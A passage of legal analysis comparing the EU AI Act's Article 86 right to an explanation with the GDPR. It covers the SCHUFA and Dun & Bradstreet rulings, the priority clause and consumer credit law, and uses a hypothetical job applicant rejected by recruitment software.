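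The criticism of the wording is fair, but her view of the officer's reply seems too pessimistic. In light of Recital 171, an explanation is hard to call "meaningful" if it gives the traveller no basis for exercising her rights. The Charter argument is strong against public authorities but much weaker for the bookkeeper. The text of Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions and bodies, although the Court of Justice applies a similar general principle to national authorities that implement EU law. Neither binds a private employer. Article 47 would help the bookkeeper if she sued, because the court would have to give her an effective way to enforce the right.

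Kaminski's principle that what people must be told depends on their other rights answers part of the criticism, and it can also be used against a private company. Under it, neither the officer's reply nor the employer's first one is enough. The "multi-layered" explanations she and Malgieri recommended in earlier work on the GDPR would answer another part. An account of one rejection cannot show whether the software routinely marks women down, so the bookkeeper also needs information about how it treats applicants in general. But no reading of "clear and meaningful" requires the vendor to answer her employer's questions about her score, or adds Article 86 to the list of duties in Article 99(4).

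## What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

Article 86 adds most when a human makes the decision with the help of software. If the software decides alone, the GDPR usually already gives the affected person a right to an explanation, and Article 86(3), the priority clause, then limits the new right.

### The priority clause

Under the priority clause, which Górski quotes in full, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not otherwise provide the same right. The clause does not name the GDPR, so any EU law that provides the same right could displace Article 86. BEUC finds another version of the right in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A national law could not displace Article 86 by itself, even one like the Polish banking provision Nizioł describes, which entitles people to an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment.

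Lawyers can read the clause in two ways. BEUC takes it to mean that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR explanation does. The European Commission reads it similarly in its summary of the article, which is not legally binding and replaces "to the extent that" with "only if". The other reading compares the two rights piece by piece, so that Article 86 still covers whatever the GDPR explanation leaves out.

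The piecemeal reading fits the wording better. On the all-or-nothing reading, even a very limited right elsewhere in EU law would stop Article 86 from applying at all, which would be odd. The GDPR still applies in full on either reading. BEUC points out that a deployer that is also a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data, must still provide everything the GDPR requires.

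Because of the priority clause, Kaminski's claim that the AI Act creates a "different" right has practical consequences. If the two rights covered the same decisions and required the same explanation, Article 86 would never apply to personal data. How different they are now depends largely on two rulings in which the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR broadly.

### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

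*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case better known as *SCHUFA*, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied the lender with negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

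That last argument would have left her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had not made a decision. The lender might have owed her one but could not have given it, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

The Court avoided this by holding that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it calculated the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The ruling also restricts the scoring itself. Because the Court read Article 22 GDPR as a prohibition, an agency in SCHUFA's position may calculate such scores only if one of the exceptions in that article applies.

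The Court did not say how often a lender must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it, and a bank that overrode one score in three might well fall outside the ruling. The case also involved two organisations. If an employer both runs the software and employs the recruiter who reads the results, the Court's broad concept of a decision still helps the applicant. But the Court's argument about the missing information is weaker there, because a single organisation made the decision and controls the system.

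### Dun & Bradstreet: what the GDPR explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

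An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK went to court again. An expert whom the Vienna Administrative Court appointed wanted the company to disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it gave CK for each factor
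- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard. According to Radtke, the Court accepted that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such counterfactual explanations can mislead people in the ways Günther and colleagues describe.

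The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right, reasoning that a person can hardly contest an automated decision, or state her view of it, without understanding why it went against her. Kaminski had made much the same argument in 2019. The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful" and treated their different meanings as complementary. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest "useful", the Romanian suggests "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish suggest "important". The English and German can also mean "intelligible".

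BEUC wants the same interpretation for Article 86, which also uses the word "meaningful". That seems right because Recital 171 of the AI Act similarly ties the explanation to the person's other rights. But unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not come with a right to contest the decision or have a human review it, so a court would have to look to discrimination law, consumer law or the GDPR itself to work out what the person needs to know.

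The Court held that a company cannot withhold an explanation merely by calling its method a trade secret, but that the person has no automatic right to see the algorithm. Courts and authorities can obtain the protected information and weigh the company's interests against the person's, as the law firm Stibbe explains in *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*. Radtke mentions closed proceedings, in which the judge sees the algorithm but the other party does not, as one safeguard. Article 86 has no procedure for trade secrets, so a court would probably use this one. If the bookkeeper's employer claimed that its vendor's method was secret, the judge could examine the weights and still order the employer to tell her that her career break had lowered her score.

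The Court of Justice's ruling covers only decisions that software makes alone. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" in those cases. That wording might allow a later court to go further, but the Court of Justice did not decide whether it does. The Court also tied the explanation to the automated use of personal data, so the ruling does not require a human who adds her own reasons to explain them.

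Kaminski and Malgieri had little time to address the ruling in their first version, because the Court gave judgment on 27 February 2025, less than eight weeks before Colorado Law listed the preprint. The published chapter came out more than fourteen months after the judgment, so they had ample time to address it there, although the dates alone do not prove that they did.

### Four kinds of decision

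The table compares the two laws after these rulings. It assumes that the decision is important enough to meet both laws' thresholds, that Article 86 has started to apply, and that no other EU law gives a right to an explanation.

| Decision | Explanation under the GDPR | What Article 86 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone, using an Annex III system | Yes, of how it used the person's data and of the result | Little, mainly the system's role in the wider procedure |
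| A human decides with the help of an Annex III system | Usually none, unless the human draws strongly on the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Software decides alone, outside Annex III | Yes | Nothing |
| An Annex III system is used, but none of the affected person's data | None | The system's role and the main elements, if such a case arises |

The bookkeeper probably belongs in the first row. The recruiter chose to stop after 30 applications, but that limit applied to everyone, and only the software determined that the bookkeeper would fall below that cutoff. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice repeated Recital 71's example of e-recruiting without human intervention. The GDPR therefore covers most of what the bookkeeper wants to know, including what the software took from her CV and why her score was low. Article 86 would add an explanation of the human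 part of the procedure, such as why the recruiter read only 30 applications.

The GDPR right is better for the applicant because it already applies, whereas Article 86 may not until December 2027. The GDPR also normally gives the company one month to answer and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of people's rights. Article 86 has no equivalent deadline or fines. Under the GDPR, she may also be able to demand that a human read her application. If none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the company should not have rejected her in this way.

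If the recruiter instead read every application and the score was the deciding factor against the bookkeeper, the company would reply that a human made the decision. She could still obtain a copy of her personal data, which should include the score, but the GDPR would probably not entitle her to an explanation of it. Article 86 would entitle her to one, at least on the broader reading of "on the basis of".

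Article 86 is most useful when an employer claims that a human made the decision. Under the GDPR alone, an employer has an incentive to put a human at the end of the process and then say that the software did not decide. Once Article 86 applies, that defence largely fails, because the article covers human decisions based on the software's output. The employer could escape both laws only by showing that the recruiter did not rely on the score. Since the bookkeeper cannot know what happened inside the company, she should ask under both laws in the same letter.

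The GDPR also helps some people whom Article 86 leaves out. Article 22 GDPR can apply even when no AI system is involved, so applicants rejected by a simple certificate filter could ask why.

### Whether the rulings leave Article 86 enough to do

AlgoSoc warned in April 2024 that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow of the equivalent right in the GDPR". This objection has become stronger since *Dun & Bradstreet*.

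Radtke gives the fullest version of this argument. He argues that the two rights have almost the same scope, because nearly every AI decision about a specific person involves their personal data. He also thinks the GDPR already requires a comprehensive explanation of the individual decision. Articles 13 and 14 already require general information in advance, so a request under Article 15 would add nothing if it produced only the same information. The Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in *Österreichische Post* (2023), which concerned the recipients of personal data, and *Dun & Bradstreet* then confirmed the point for automated decisions. In Radtke's view, Article 86 therefore mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure. He thinks that could still be valuable, for example if someone needs to know how several AI systems interacted in order to bring a product liability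 claim.

He is persuasive about the content of the explanation. An account of the procedure, the principles and the result will usually include the main elements of a decision that software made alone. His claim about scope is much weaker, because he doesn't address the word "solely" in Article 22 GDPR. Many decisions made with high-risk systems will involve a human, partly because the AI Act requires human oversight. *SCHUFA* brings some of these decisions under the GDPR, but only where the human relies heavily on the system's output.

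Nizioł concludes, by contrast, that Article 86 is broader than Article 22 GDPR. It covers partly automated decisions, decisions that use no personal data and, in her view, decisions about companies. Partly automated decisions are by far the most important of these, because companies will rarely meet the Annex III condition and decisions without personal data are hard to find.

Anonymous GPS data is her example of information outside the GDPR. But once someone uses a result to decide about a particular person, the result arguably becomes information about that person, which is close to Radtke's argument. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information can relate to a person because of its effect on them. For example, software might predict a fall in the number of invoices, after which the company cancels the bookkeeping vacancy. The software used no information about the bookkeeper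 and did not select or assess applicants, so it would probably fall outside Annex III, and the bookkeeper would have no right under Article 86 either. The last row of the table may therefore contain almost no cases.

Nizioł also applies *SCHUFA* to Article 86. If an outside organisation's score clearly shapes the final decision, she would treat the score as a decision under both laws. This would give limited help to an applicant whose employer relies on a recruitment agency's scores. If the agency's score counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, the applicant can already demand an explanation from the agency, and the priority clause removes most of what Article 86 would add. The applicant would still need Article 86 to learn from the employer how it used the score.

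*Déjà vu?* (2025), which compares Article 22 GDPR with Article 86, also concludes that Article 86 gives "complementary protection" despite the apparent similarities. This is a fair description of the two laws as a whole, but it fits human decisions much better than fully automated ones, where Article 86 adds only a little to the explanation a person can already get under the GDPR.

Where Article 86 does apply, the GDPR can also help courts interpret it. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They sorted the disputes into questions about the right's scope, its content and its balance with other interests, and argued that all three kinds of question will arise again under the AI Act.

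Some earlier rulings under the GDPR should not carry over to Article 86. Górski, who draws on Kaminski and Malgieri's work, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the general weights in their systems, not the ones that mattered in the individual case. Those rulings came before *Dun & Bradstreet*, which requires an explanation of the result. They are also hard to reconcile with Article 86, which requires an explanation of the main elements "of the decision taken". The national courts' approach to balancing explanation against trade secrecy has held up better. They generally allowed companies to keep source code and exact parameters secret but expected them to reveal the categories of data and the main factors. An employer could do the same under Article 86 without disclosing its vendor's code or parameters.

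### Consumer credit

Like the GDPR, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive can displace Article 86 in credit scoring. Article 18(8) of the directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring.

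His argument is strong for ordinary consumer loans. The directive requires only that the assessment "involves" automated processing, so it also covers decisions by a loan officer who merely consults a score. It therefore fills a gap in consumer lending, and Article 86 gets most of its value in recruitment from filling the same gap there. The explanation the directive requires is at least as detailed as Article 86's, except perhaps on the system's exact role in the procedure.

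But his conclusion goes too far if it is meant to cover all credit scoring. The directive does not cover mortgages, loans above €100,000 or loans to sole traders for their businesses. It would probably not have helped CK either, because an ordinary mobile phone contract is a continuing service, not a loan. People in these situations would still need the GDPR or Article 86. The directive also binds lenders only through national legislation, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, its consumers may have a right under the directive that they cannot enforce against a private bank, and it would be perverse to deny them Article 86 because of that right.

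### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, separately from the AI Act changes that became law in July 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described Article 22 in its original terms in October 2026, which suggests that legislators had not yet changed the article.

The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations where organisations may let software decide alone. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. More automated decisions would become lawful, but Article 15 would still require organisations to explain them. The division between the two laws would therefore stay roughly where it is. If employers responded by removing humans from their decisions, more applicants would have a right to an explanation under the GDPR instead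 of Article 86.

A proposed change to Article 12 could matter more for explanations. It would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An employer might try this against the bookkeeper, arguing that she only wants evidence for a discrimination claim. She would have a good answer, because the court in *Dun & Bradstreet* treated contesting a decision as a central purpose of the right. If the employer still succeeded, a court would have to decide whether the GDPR still "provided for" her right to an explanation. If it did not, the priority clause would no longer bar her from asking again under Article 86.
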